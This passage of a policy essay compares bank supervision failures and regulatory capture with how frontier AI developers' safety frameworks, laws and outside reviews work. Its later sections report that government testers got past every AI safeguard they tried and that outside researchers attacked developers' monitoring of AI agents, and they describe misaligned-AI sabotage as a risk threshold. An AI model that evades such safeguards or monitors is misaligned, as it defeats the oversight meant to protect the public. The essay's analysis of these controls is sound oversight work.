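Anyone could see this in the bank's published accounts. The FSA's auditors concluded that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about how changing markets could threaten its business model. Between January 2005 and August 2007, supervisors held only eight regular meetings with the bank, five of them on a single day. After a full assessment in early 2006, the FSA set the bank no programme of improvements and allowed up to three years before the next assessment. The senior staff who approved these decisions did not have to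 see any detailed financial analysis of the bank.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors wrote many findings but were slow to enforce them. Northern Rock's supervisor, the FSA, hardly engaged with the bank at all, so that case doesn't show that inspecting controls fails. The FSA even relaxed its requirements in one respect when, on 29 June 2007, it approved Northern Rock's use of its own models to calculate how much capital it needed. The bank took this as grounds for a higher dividend, which it announced on 25 July, about two weeks before it lost access to market funding.

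### HBOS

HBOS, formed by the 2001 merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, is a better test of supervision through controls. It lent heavily to property companies, relied on short-term market borrowing, and needed a government rescue in October 2008. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards later found that its corporate lending division lost about £25 billion over the next few years, roughly a fifth of the division's loans.

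The FSA worried early on that HBOS's controls were not keeping up with its growth, so it had the accounting firm PwC produce a "skilled person" report on the bank's risk management. PwC reported in 2004 that the framework was broadly appropriate, and this reassured the FSA. The review covered how HBOS managed risk, so it was weak evidence about the quality of the bank's loans.

The Parliamentary Commission had already called the FSA "a dog barking up the wrong tree" when the PRA and the FCA published their joint review of HBOS's failure in November 2015. The two regulators found that the FSA had trusted the bank's senior managers too much and paid too little attention to its loan quality and liquidity. Supervisors also spent a lot of time on the new international capital rules.

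These mistakes extended beyond one team. In a 2009 review of the crisis, the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, wrote that the authority had concentrated on banks' structures, processes and reporting systems, and had assumed that well-organised banks with competent managers would make sensible decisions about risk. At HBOS, a supervisor could have found an orderly committee approving loans to property developers and still not known whether the developers could repay them.

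The FSA's successors wrote the 2015 review seven years after the rescue, so both hindsight and self-interest could have shaped it. Parliament's Treasury Committee had outside advisers check the work. In a separate report, the barrister Andrew Green criticised the FSA for limiting its enforcement investigation to one senior manager, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. The FSA fined Cummings £500,000 and banned him from the industry in 2012. Green thought the FSA should also have considered investigating others, including former chief executives.

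### What supervisors missed and what they left alone

| Bank | Largely missed | Seen but not pursued | Hard to find by inspecting controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | How quickly a tight network of uninsured depositors could leave | Failed stress tests, altered assumptions and breached limits | A run of $40 billion in one day |
| Northern Rock | How long several funding markets could stay shut at once | Heavy dependence on those markets | A worldwide freeze in mortgage-backed lending |
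| HBOS | How bad the corporate loans were | Growth that outpaced its controls | The depth of the recession and the collapse in property prices |

The middle column is the strongest evidence against the supervisors because it relies least on hindsight. In 2022 nobody could be sure that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would panic, but supervisors knew that the bank was failing its own test and then changing the test. They already had enough information and needed to act on it.

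Acting sooner might still not have saved the bank. The reviewers thought that better emergency borrowing arrangements would probably not have prevented the failure, though they could have made it more orderly. If supervisors had forced the bank to fill its entire stress-test shortfall, it would have had roughly $20 billion more in ready cash, but customers were trying to withdraw about $140 billion in two days. The extra cash might have helped earlier, by sparing the bank the bond sale that alarmed its customers. Forcing the bank to switch to shorter-term bonds in 2021 would have done more, but supervisors would then have been intervening in its investments rather than its controls.

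Earlier bank runs were also poor guides. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. A stress test based on that run would have been far too mild, even though it would have looked severe.

First Republic was the hardest case for an inspector. It relied less on uninsured deposits and was less exposed to interest rates than the other two American banks, though it was above the industry average on both. It failed more than a month after them, as its depositors panicked. Tarullo thinks there is a good case that it would have survived if the other two had not failed. If he is right, a main cause of its failure was the other two banks' controls, and an examiner at First Republic could have found only that it was vulnerable.

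Fixed rules could have caught some of the problems that supervisors did not act on. Under the rules in force before 2019, Silicon Valley Bank would have had to meet a standard liquidity requirement, and the reviewers estimate that it would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The bank could not have removed this shortfall by changing its own assumptions. This supports using a fixed, standard measure alongside supervisors' judgement, although the bank might have limited its growth to stay below the threshold for the requirement.

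### The American turn towards financial risk

Two months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest American banks, told Congress that supervision had lost its focus and come to resemble management consulting (House Oversight Committee, 2023). He wanted examiners to concentrate on the core financial risks that had caused the bank to fail, and he did not want tougher supervision or more rules.

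Bank regulators appointed by President Trump have since adopted much of this view. In October 2025 two of the three federal bank regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the legal basis for many enforcement actions. An imprudent practice would generally count only if it was likely to materially harm the bank's finances. They proposed a similar limit on matters requiring attention. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal, but Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has indicated that the Fed follows the same standard.

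The Federal Reserve also changed how it rates large banks. It gives them separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A bank used to need a satisfactory rating on all three to count as "well managed", a status it needs to expand freely into businesses such as investment banking. Now a bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as well managed even if its governance and controls are deficient.

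In April 2026 the Federal Reserve updated its operating principles for supervisors, and staff now need specific approval for any horizontal examination. Tarullo accepts some limit on these examinations where supervisors used them to impose one procedure on every bank, but he thinks the new requirement goes much further. The Federal Reserve has also announced plans to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

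These changes have different legal standing. The new rating system has been final since November 2025. The operating principles are instructions to staff and need no further rulemaking. The definition of an unsafe or unsound practice was still a proposal when Tarullo discussed it in the summer of 2026.

Bowman argues that supervisors had become preoccupied with processes and documentation. In a June 2025 speech, she said that about two-thirds of large banks had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, although most of them met every expectation for capital and liquidity. This could mean that the ratings had stopped measuring danger. The findings at Silicon Valley Bank also support her argument, since 13 were about technology and data and only one was about interest rates.

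Tarullo agrees that supervisors can be too fussy and too lax, sometimes at the same bank. They may insist on their preferred paperwork for a minor matter while missing a serious risk. But he calls the new policy "badly misguided" because a bank can meet the capital rules while its risk grows. To detect this, supervisors have to check the bank's models and lending standards, which is also a review of process. He adds that outsiders can't tell which checks supervisors have dropped and may find out only when a shock causes unexpected losses.

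Silicon Valley Bank is a difficult case for Bowman's position. In August 2022, seven months before it failed, the bank had satisfactory ratings for capital and liquidity and a deficient rating for governance and controls, which was the only clear warning among the three. By Tarullo's account of the new system, that deficient rating would no longer have been enough to stop the bank from counting as well managed.

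Her supporters could reply that the liquidity rating was wrong, and that supervisors who concentrated on financial risk would have got it right. That is possible for the second half of 2022, when supervisors had the failed stress test results. It is less likely for 2021, when the bank was profitable and held many government bonds. Supervisors would have struggled that year to show that a badly designed stress test was likely to cause material financial harm. If they had therefore issued no finding, the bank might not have redesigned the test, which would have left them no failed results to act on a year later.

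## Why supervisors tick boxes or side with firms

Supervisors wrote 31 findings about Silicon Valley Bank, only one of them on interest rates, and were slow to act on the evidence that mattered most. Their agency may have steered them towards the wrong work, or they may have been too close to the bank. The second explanation is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees at the public's expense. The difference matters because tighter control of examiners may reduce capture but make box-ticking worse.

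### How priorities become a checklist

According to Tarullo, the officials who run a supervisory agency can't watch what examiners do at each bank, and much of what examiners learn comes from conversations and impressions that leave little record. These officials hear about examiners who demand too much, because banks complain to them or to a friendly member of Congress, but they rarely hear about a danger that an examiner missed.

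Leaders therefore set priorities. They see reports from many banks, so they may notice a risky trend before the examiners at any single bank do. Each new priority is added to the existing ones, and managers set up procedures to confirm that examiners have covered them all, so the priorities become in effect a checklist, and sometimes an actual one.

An examiner learns from the checklist what her superiors want. If she neglects a listed item to pursue a concern that isn't on the list, she risks a reprimand. If she asks to take enforcement action over that concern, her superiors may refuse, and the bank may start to ignore her if it learns she has lost their backing. If she sticks to the list and the bank later fails for a reason that wasn't on it, she can at least show that she followed instructions.

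Suppose an examiner thinks a risk missing from her checklist has a 1% chance of bringing down the bank, and that her superiors are 25% likely to dismiss her concern if she raises it. Raising it would protect her from blame. On career grounds alone, she should speak up only if taking the blame for a failure would hurt her more than 25 times as much as having her concern dismissed. If following the checklist would halve her blame, full blame would have to hurt more than 50 times as much. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this over the years, and they generally reasoned that failure is unlikely and distant, while the consequences of departing from their leaders' priorities are immediate.

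A long list of priorities also uses up examiners' time. An examiner with 100 working days and eight priorities that take ten days each has 20 days left for anything else, and two more priorities would use those up. Leaders who care most about rigorous supervision may put the most dangers on the list, and so leave their examiners the least time to find others.

The same list can make examiners too demanding. They may issue formal findings over minor faults to show that they have covered an item, or insist that a bank adopt a "best practice" when its own method works just as well. A bank could then receive a dozen findings about its committee papers while examiners fail to ask about its bonds.

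Leaders who want lighter supervision have an easier task. They can demand more proof before approving enforcement, which Tarullo calls a form of "stealth deregulation" because the written rules stay the same and outsiders can't see the change. Some examiners have also weakened or ignored instructions they disliked, and reported that they and the bank had complied.

As a former Federal Reserve governor, Tarullo knows how the agency works, but he calls his questioning of supervisors "decidedly unscientific". The Silicon Valley Bank record fits both his account and a simpler one, in which leaders signalled that examiners should be lenient. Researchers with access to confidential files could test his account by checking whether the problems that later caused losses were on the priority lists, and how much time examiners spent on issues not on them.

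### Capture by prospective jobs

The most familiar theory of capture is that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for one. The economist Edward Kane offered a version of this theory after the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, arguing that supervisors kept failing thrifts open until they could leave government with their reputations intact. But a bank may prefer to hire someone who knows the rules thoroughly and has enforced them, in which case wanting a bank job would make examiners stricter.

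Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, compared these theories using about 34,000 CVs, from a professional networking site, of people who had worked for a US bank regulator. If examiners trade leniency for jobs, fewer should move to the private sector when enforcement is heavy. If banks want expertise, more should move at those times, and more people should also join the regulators to acquire it. They measured enforcement by counting severe formal actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was heavier, which favours the expertise theory.

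The comparison can't rule out favours by individual examiners. One examiner might spare a bank while her colleagues punish ten others, and the state's enforcement total would still be high. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve" on this point. A demand for expertise isn't entirely reassuring either, because it gives regulators a reason to favour complicated rules that only they understand.

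In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used the records of 22 million federal employees and found evidence that some officials hold down their pay to avoid a restriction on what they can do after leaving. Officials whose basic pay passes a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their former agency on a new employer's behalf for a year after they leave. This gives them a reason to stay just below the threshold, and in 33 agencies, including the FDIC, salaries bunched there. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of the staff at these agencies respond to the incentive, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay.

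The restriction began to apply to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, in 2014, and bunching appeared there only afterwards. SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose job prospects outside the agency had just worsened, then brought more enforcement actions relative to those below it. This is stronger evidence about incentives than the CVs, because a change in the law altered some officials' prospects but not others'. But it concerns lawyers at a markets regulator rather than bank examiners, and a count of enforcement actions doesn't show whether the extra ones were worth bringing.

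Duchin and Wang (2024), however, traced the careers of senior federal regulators in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* and found stricter enforcement among those who moved between government and business. Related work by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang suggests that these officials are building a reputation for competence. But officials who move may simply be more energetic than those who stay, regardless of how their job prospects affect them.

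*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that in the quarter after a financial firm hired a former regulator, measures of its risk fell and signs of risk management increased, especially if the recruit came from a prudential regulator. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms hire former regulators mainly to get away with more risk. The firm's shares also rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced the appointment, according to the journal's summary of the paper. Investors might have been pleased about better risk management or better connections.

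These results are compatible, since strict enforcement may raise demand for people who understand the rules while the hope of a job still softens some decisions by some officials. The evidence offers little support for the idea that bank examiners as a group go easy on banks in exchange for jobs, but it doesn't rule out that individual examiners do.

### Capture by shared outlook

Examiners may come to think like bankers even if they never want to work for a bank. Regulators assign examiners full time to large American banks, often in the banks' offices. These examiners see the same managers every week, hear them say that demands are impractical, and have to keep working with them after an argument.

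The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, told the US Senate that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked him in 2009 to study systemic risk (Beim, 2014). Beim's team interviewed New York Fed staff about what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. Some thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and followed them up less forcefully. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

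The report also described staff who feared contradicting their superiors and a search for consensus that weakened findings. These faults would produce timid supervision even if nobody sympathised with the banks. Interviews after a crisis can't separate the effects of these faults from those of sympathy with the banks, and people who felt overruled had a reason to blame capture. The New York Fed did not publish the report, which became public through the official inquiry into the crisis.

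Beim's report left open whether the culture could change. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings. She said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied firing her for that reason. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2014, a senator cited former employees' accounts as signs of a return to "business as usual".

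### Capture by dependence on the firm's information

Even a supervisor who doesn't want a job at a bank or share its outlook may have to rely on what the bank tells her. This dependence has probably grown. Tarullo calculates that the five largest US bank holding companies had $13.2 trillion of assets in 2024, more than three times as much as the top five in 1999 after adjusting for inflation. The number of examiners at the OCC grew by about 27% over the same period. The work is also harder, since a supervisor can judge a loan by reading the file but may need help from the designers of a complex derivative to judge it.

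*Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the OCC guards against capture. GAO interviewed 69 people who supervised large banks and read the files of three examinations. About half said their teams discussed preliminary findings with the bank at a "pre-exit conference" before the formal closing meeting. Six said that what they learned there could change the findings. Banks also sometimes bypassed the examiners and went to senior officials, some of whom then dealt with the bank without necessarily telling the team.

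Such contact is often useful because the bank may correct a factual error, but it also gives the bank a chance to persuade examiners to drop a finding. Bankers may have a financial reason to try, since OCC officials and some staff told the auditors that some bankers earn bonuses for avoiding formal criticism.

The files did not show which had happened. None of the three included notes of meetings with the bank or of the team's own deliberations. In two of the examinations, staff had proposed formal findings that did not appear in the final letter, and the files did not record why. One final letter was the ninth draft, and the team had deleted the earlier eight, as OCC policy required.

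Three files are too few to represent a whole agency. GAO found that the OCC would have struggled to notice if a bank had captured anyone, though it did not find that this had happened. When the OCC assessed its own risk of capture, it considered only the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated between banks. It also relied on employees to tell their managers about conflicts of interest, and nobody had to check the agency's own records before assigning an employee to a bank.

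The OCC replied that talking to banks is essential to supervision and that it saw no link between this and capture. It agreed with only one of the nine recommendations, but GAO now lists seven as implemented. For example, examiners must now record why they dropped a proposed finding. GAO also counts its recommendation to keep drafts as implemented, largely because of this requirement, although an explanation written afterwards may omit what a draft would have shown. The two recommendations still open are to track informal advice to banks and to check for conflicts before assigning staff. GAO's reviews of the Federal Reserve (2017) and the FDIC (2020) also found gaps in their defences against capture.

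### Political pressure in good times

Supervisors grade banks more leniently while risks build, partly for political reasons. Tarullo points out that most regulation has organised supporters, such as workers who want safer factories. But in a boom almost nobody campaigns for banks to lend less. Borrowers want credit, deposit insurance protects most savers, and the next crisis seems far away. Even community groups that usually favour regulation recently opposed a proposal to make banks hold more capital against mortgages with small down payments, because it would have meant fewer loans for poorer buyers.

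Supervisors can see a danger and still meet resistance from the people meant to hold them accountable. In January 2006, federal agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Banks objected, and at a hearing that September, members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the crisis that followed, many with heavy losses on commercial property.

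Independence is supposed to protect agencies from this pressure, but that protection is shrinking in the United States. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not shield the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, though probably not to the Federal Reserve. Officials whom a president can dismiss at will have more reason to favor growth before an election, even if it reduces safety later.

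### What the remedies do and what they cost

Regulators rotate staff so that examiners leave a bank before they start to identify with it. The OCC moves the head of each large-bank team every five years. Team leaders rotate every ten, but moving to a different subject at the same bank counts, so a team leader could spend 20 years at one bank. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that GAO found no rotation requirement for the FDIC's case managers in 2024. GAO's argument for rotation is plausible, but its 2019 review did not test whether newcomers are stricter. Rotation also loses knowledge. If an examiner needs a year to understand a complicated bank, she spends a fifth of a five-year rotation learning it, and half of a two-year rotation. New arrivals may also hesitate to overturn their predecessors' ratings, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

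A related idea is moving examiners out of banks' offices. The OCC planned to do this at large banks, but American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that the OCC's new head dropped the plan as impractical. Moving examiners away may also mean losing private information, which could explain why on-site examiners deviate slightly more often from what the existing data would predict.

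Cooling-off periods limit whom officials can work for soon after leaving, or what they can do for a new employer. For a year after leaving, a senior OCC examiner may not take pay from a bank she recently supervised. This remedy has the best evidence behind it, but its estimated effects are small. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, doubling the one-year restriction on contact would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because officials can keep their salaries below the level at which the restriction applies.

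PBS reported that Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, wanted to ban regulators for life from working for any institution they had regulated. The model does not test a ban this strict, but the CVs suggest it might deter better-educated staff, who already leave regulators sooner. Of those who started in 1988, about 88% stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. A ban would probably deter the most people where private employers pay far more than government, as AI companies do.

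Horizontal examinations make it harder for a team to excuse the bank it supervises, because officials can see how other teams treated the same fault. They also make supervisors less dependent on a single firm's explanations. But leaders choose the subject, so every such examination adds an item to the checklist. None of the studies described here isolates the effect of horizontal examinations on capture.

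Overlapping supervision has been better tested. When federal and state examiners take turns at the same bank, the federal ones are tougher, so a second agency can expose leniency in the first. Amit Seru, who helped to establish this, told a Hoover Institution seminar that regulators with overlapping powers often face different incentives. But overlap also subjects banks to inconsistent demands, and each agency may leave a problem to the other. One of the OCC files includes a note, on a dropped finding, that another regulator planned to review the issue. The Gambling Commission and the FCA similarly lost time working out which of them should deal with Football Index.

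Peer review brings in supervisors who have no stake in past decisions. The OCC commissioned one from an international group in 2013 and said in 2016 that it had addressed every recommendation. GAO still found the gaps described above, so carrying out a review's recommendations is weak evidence that an agency can detect capture. GAO also favours several layers of internal review because they stop one captured examiner from deciding alone, but Beim's interviewees described internal reviews that gradually weakened findings.

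The Federal Reserve tried to get the benefits without that drawback at the eight American banks that count as important to the global financial system. Its committees bring together examiners from different banks, economists and market specialists, and let people raise a worry informally before they risk a formal refusal. Tarullo thinks this structure is better able to spot new dangers, but finds its success hard to judge. Some participants told him it had become rigid. Extending it to thousands of other banks would take far more expert staff than the agencies have.

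Publishing findings would let outsiders see which warnings supervisors gave and how long they waited, but not what they failed to notice. Tarullo expects that publication would lead supervisors to put less in writing. OCC examiners could use informal recommendations, which they may already give orally and which the agency does not track. Publishing a serious warning could also start a run on the bank.

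Some academics would instead pay examiners a bonus linked to the market price of the bank's shares and debt. But prices can't reflect a danger that only an examiner could find, and a bank may fail years after its examiner has moved on. Tarullo sees more promise in an AI system that would search supervisory files and market data for problems nobody had put on a list. Examiners would have to investigate each warning and report what they did about it. This requirement may matter more than the software, because a Federal Reserve model had already indicated a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank and nobody followed it up.

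## What is known about the controls of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers have mostly checked their own controls, whereas officials have examined banks for well over a century. Outsiders know about AI developers' controls from the safety frameworks they publish, a few outside reviews and, since the summer of 2026, a series of incidents.

### A safety framework as a chain of controls

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes one of the more detailed frameworks. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. An inspector could read it as a chain of controls in which, with some exceptions, a threshold leads to a test, a safeguard and a decision.

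The thresholds describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. (A misaligned AI is one that acts against its developer's intentions.)

| Threshold | A model crosses it if it can | Safeguards Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filters on the model's answers, vetting of exempted users, protection against theft |
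| New chemical or biological weapons | Do the work of a world-leading specialist whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit | The same protections or stronger, over more kinds of use |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Monitoring, with the results in published reports |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, stronger security, tests of the model's behaviour |

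An inspector can check whether a customer crossed a casino's £2,000 trigger because it is a number, but Anthropic's own staff must judge whether a model can "significantly help" somebody make a weapon. Anthropic's policy doesn't prescribe the tests they must use. The company dropped fixed tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Instead, staff gather their evidence every three to six months in a Risk Report, where they argue how large each risk is. If they decide between reports that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than any the company has analysed publicly, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days.

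The safeguards against using the model to make weapons are easier to inspect. Separate programs called classifiers read users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous exchanges. Trusted users can get an exemption. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and it guards the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, judge whether the Risk Report is adequate and decide what the company may go on to train or release. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers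 already create.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally. It would now delay a model that had crossed the research threshold if Anthropic clearly led the field, or if all the competitors with such models had strong safeguards and Anthropic did not. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

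Anthropic's reason for the exception is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to careless ones. The argument is serious, but the exception makes the control hard to inspect, because whether it applies depends on how capable and how safe competitors' unreleased models are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

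Anthropic's policy provides for an outside firm to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the Risk Report came out on time with the right approvals without checking whether its conclusions were right. An outside review of the reasoning is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the published report leaves out a great deal. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. Substantiated and serious reports of breaches go to Anthropic's board, whereas in Braithwaite's scheme of enforced self-regulation, a firm's compliance group must tell the regulator when management overrules it.

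### Thresholds that move

A developer can also change its thresholds. Until May 2026, a model met Anthropic's threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Now a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's models might have met the old threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company concluded in August that they may give people trying to make such weapons significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

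Silicon Valley Bank also changed an assumption after its own test produced an unwelcome result. Anthropic, however, published its change with a date and a reason, which was to match the threat it is concerned about more closely. An inspector would need the test results and internal messages from the weeks before the change to tell whether it corrected the assumption or was merely convenient.

An earlier revision raises the same question. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first released models under its stricter safeguards, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves those safeguards had to stop. Until then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Its stated reason was that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

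The automated research threshold has changed twice since the February rewrite. Anthropic counts it as crossed only if progress speeds up, so a model that did most of the research would not cross it if other causes slowed progress. The company estimates that AI has made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. But its clearest tests can no longer measure improvements because the models already score near the maximum, which weakens any control that depends on the threshold.

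### What officials can see, demand and punish

GovAI credits company frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A duty to publish a framework gives officials evidence of how a developer's controls are designed. But they need the power to examine files, systems or staff to learn how the controls operate, and few officials have it.

| Law or order | What officials receive | Power to inspect | Penalty |
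|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Frameworks and model reports from companies that signed the Code of Practice, and reports of serious incidents | Can demand documents and test the model, including through its source code | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| California's SB 53 | The published framework, summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of critical incidents | No routine inspection | Up to $1 million per violation |
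| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No routine inspection | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Leading models, up to 30 days before release | Voluntary access to the model | None in the order |

The EU's rules go furthest. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories write a safety framework and give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since August 2026. It can bring in independent experts to test a model, and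 can order the developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the market.

This is a real inspection power, although it mainly covers documents and models. An official who tests a model through the public interface would learn how well the classifiers work there, but nothing about a version that employees or contractors use without those classifiers.

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue over a breach, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. But officials do not visit developers to check whether they follow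 their frameworks. The largest fine for a single violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the full duties cover, half the share of revenue that Entain paid.

New York has placed its AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers and employs examiners to inspect them. The RAISE Act relies on disclosure, however, and does not provide for those examiners to inspect AI companies. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they have determined that one occurred.

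Federal practice has departed from the text of the June order, which calls for a "voluntary framework" and disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Federal officials can therefore stop a release, which is a stronger penalty than any state fine. But they get to inspect only finished models shortly before launch, and much of the trouble in 2026 came from models that had not reached that stage.

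Companies can also keep their legally enforceable commitments separate from their internal practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices match the California and EU rules. The company described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for those practices and said it includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. If regulators can punish only breaches of the legal documents, they cannot enforce the practices that appear only elsewhere.

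Ambiguous wording in a published framework can prevent enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with strong hacking abilities, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Daniel's casino, by contrast, had promised a conversation within a day, so a three-week wait clearly broke the promise.

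### Grading the documents

Outsiders can assess the frameworks that developers publish. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

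The 52% figure is the most useful of these because it reflects weaknesses shared across the industry. The scores depend on how strict the criteria are, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. They also assess only the design of controls, so a company could raise its score by improving the wording of its policies without changing its practices. TD Bank's policies would probably have scored well on such an assessment.

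### What outside reviewers have found

Testing a safeguard gives better evidence than reading about it. Anthropic lists the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research group METR among the organisations that have tested its models. The first two are government bodies, and they test by agreement with the developer.

The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes attempts to defeat the safeguards that stop models from helping with dangerous requests, which is the nearest equivalent to a covert test of a bank. The testers found a way through every system they tried. They needed about ten minutes to find a method that worked across a range of biological questions with one model, but more than seven hours with another released six months later. Some safeguards had therefore improved a great deal, but none of those tested was secure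 against a skilled and patient attacker.

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do without human help, has had more access inside the companies. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions) and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. The findings show that a short visit with the right access can find faults that a company's own staff have missed. They don't prove that either system was bad, since three weeks of expert attack would find weaknesses in almost any system.

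METR has also reviewed developers' reasoning. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) disagreed with the argument, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion too if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field.

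METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about what the model could do, and that it counted one missing answer as a no. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had answered no, as many as 17% of their colleagues might have answered yes, by the same arithmetic as for a clean safety record. An official who checked only that a Risk Report existed would still have passed it.

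Reviews of this kind leave a better record than some official ones. Anthropic changed the report in response to METR's comments. METR published reviews of both versions and told readers to start with the original. In March, METR (2026) had handled a report on the danger of sabotage by the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the same way, after reading the unredacted version. The OCC, by contrast, deleted eight drafts of a letter to a bank.

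The nearest thing to a horizontal examination is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR assess the danger from misaligned agents operating inside the companies. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment covered only the month to 16 March, so it can't show how dangerous models introduced after that are. Most of the incidents that OpenAI later disclosed took place in May and June.

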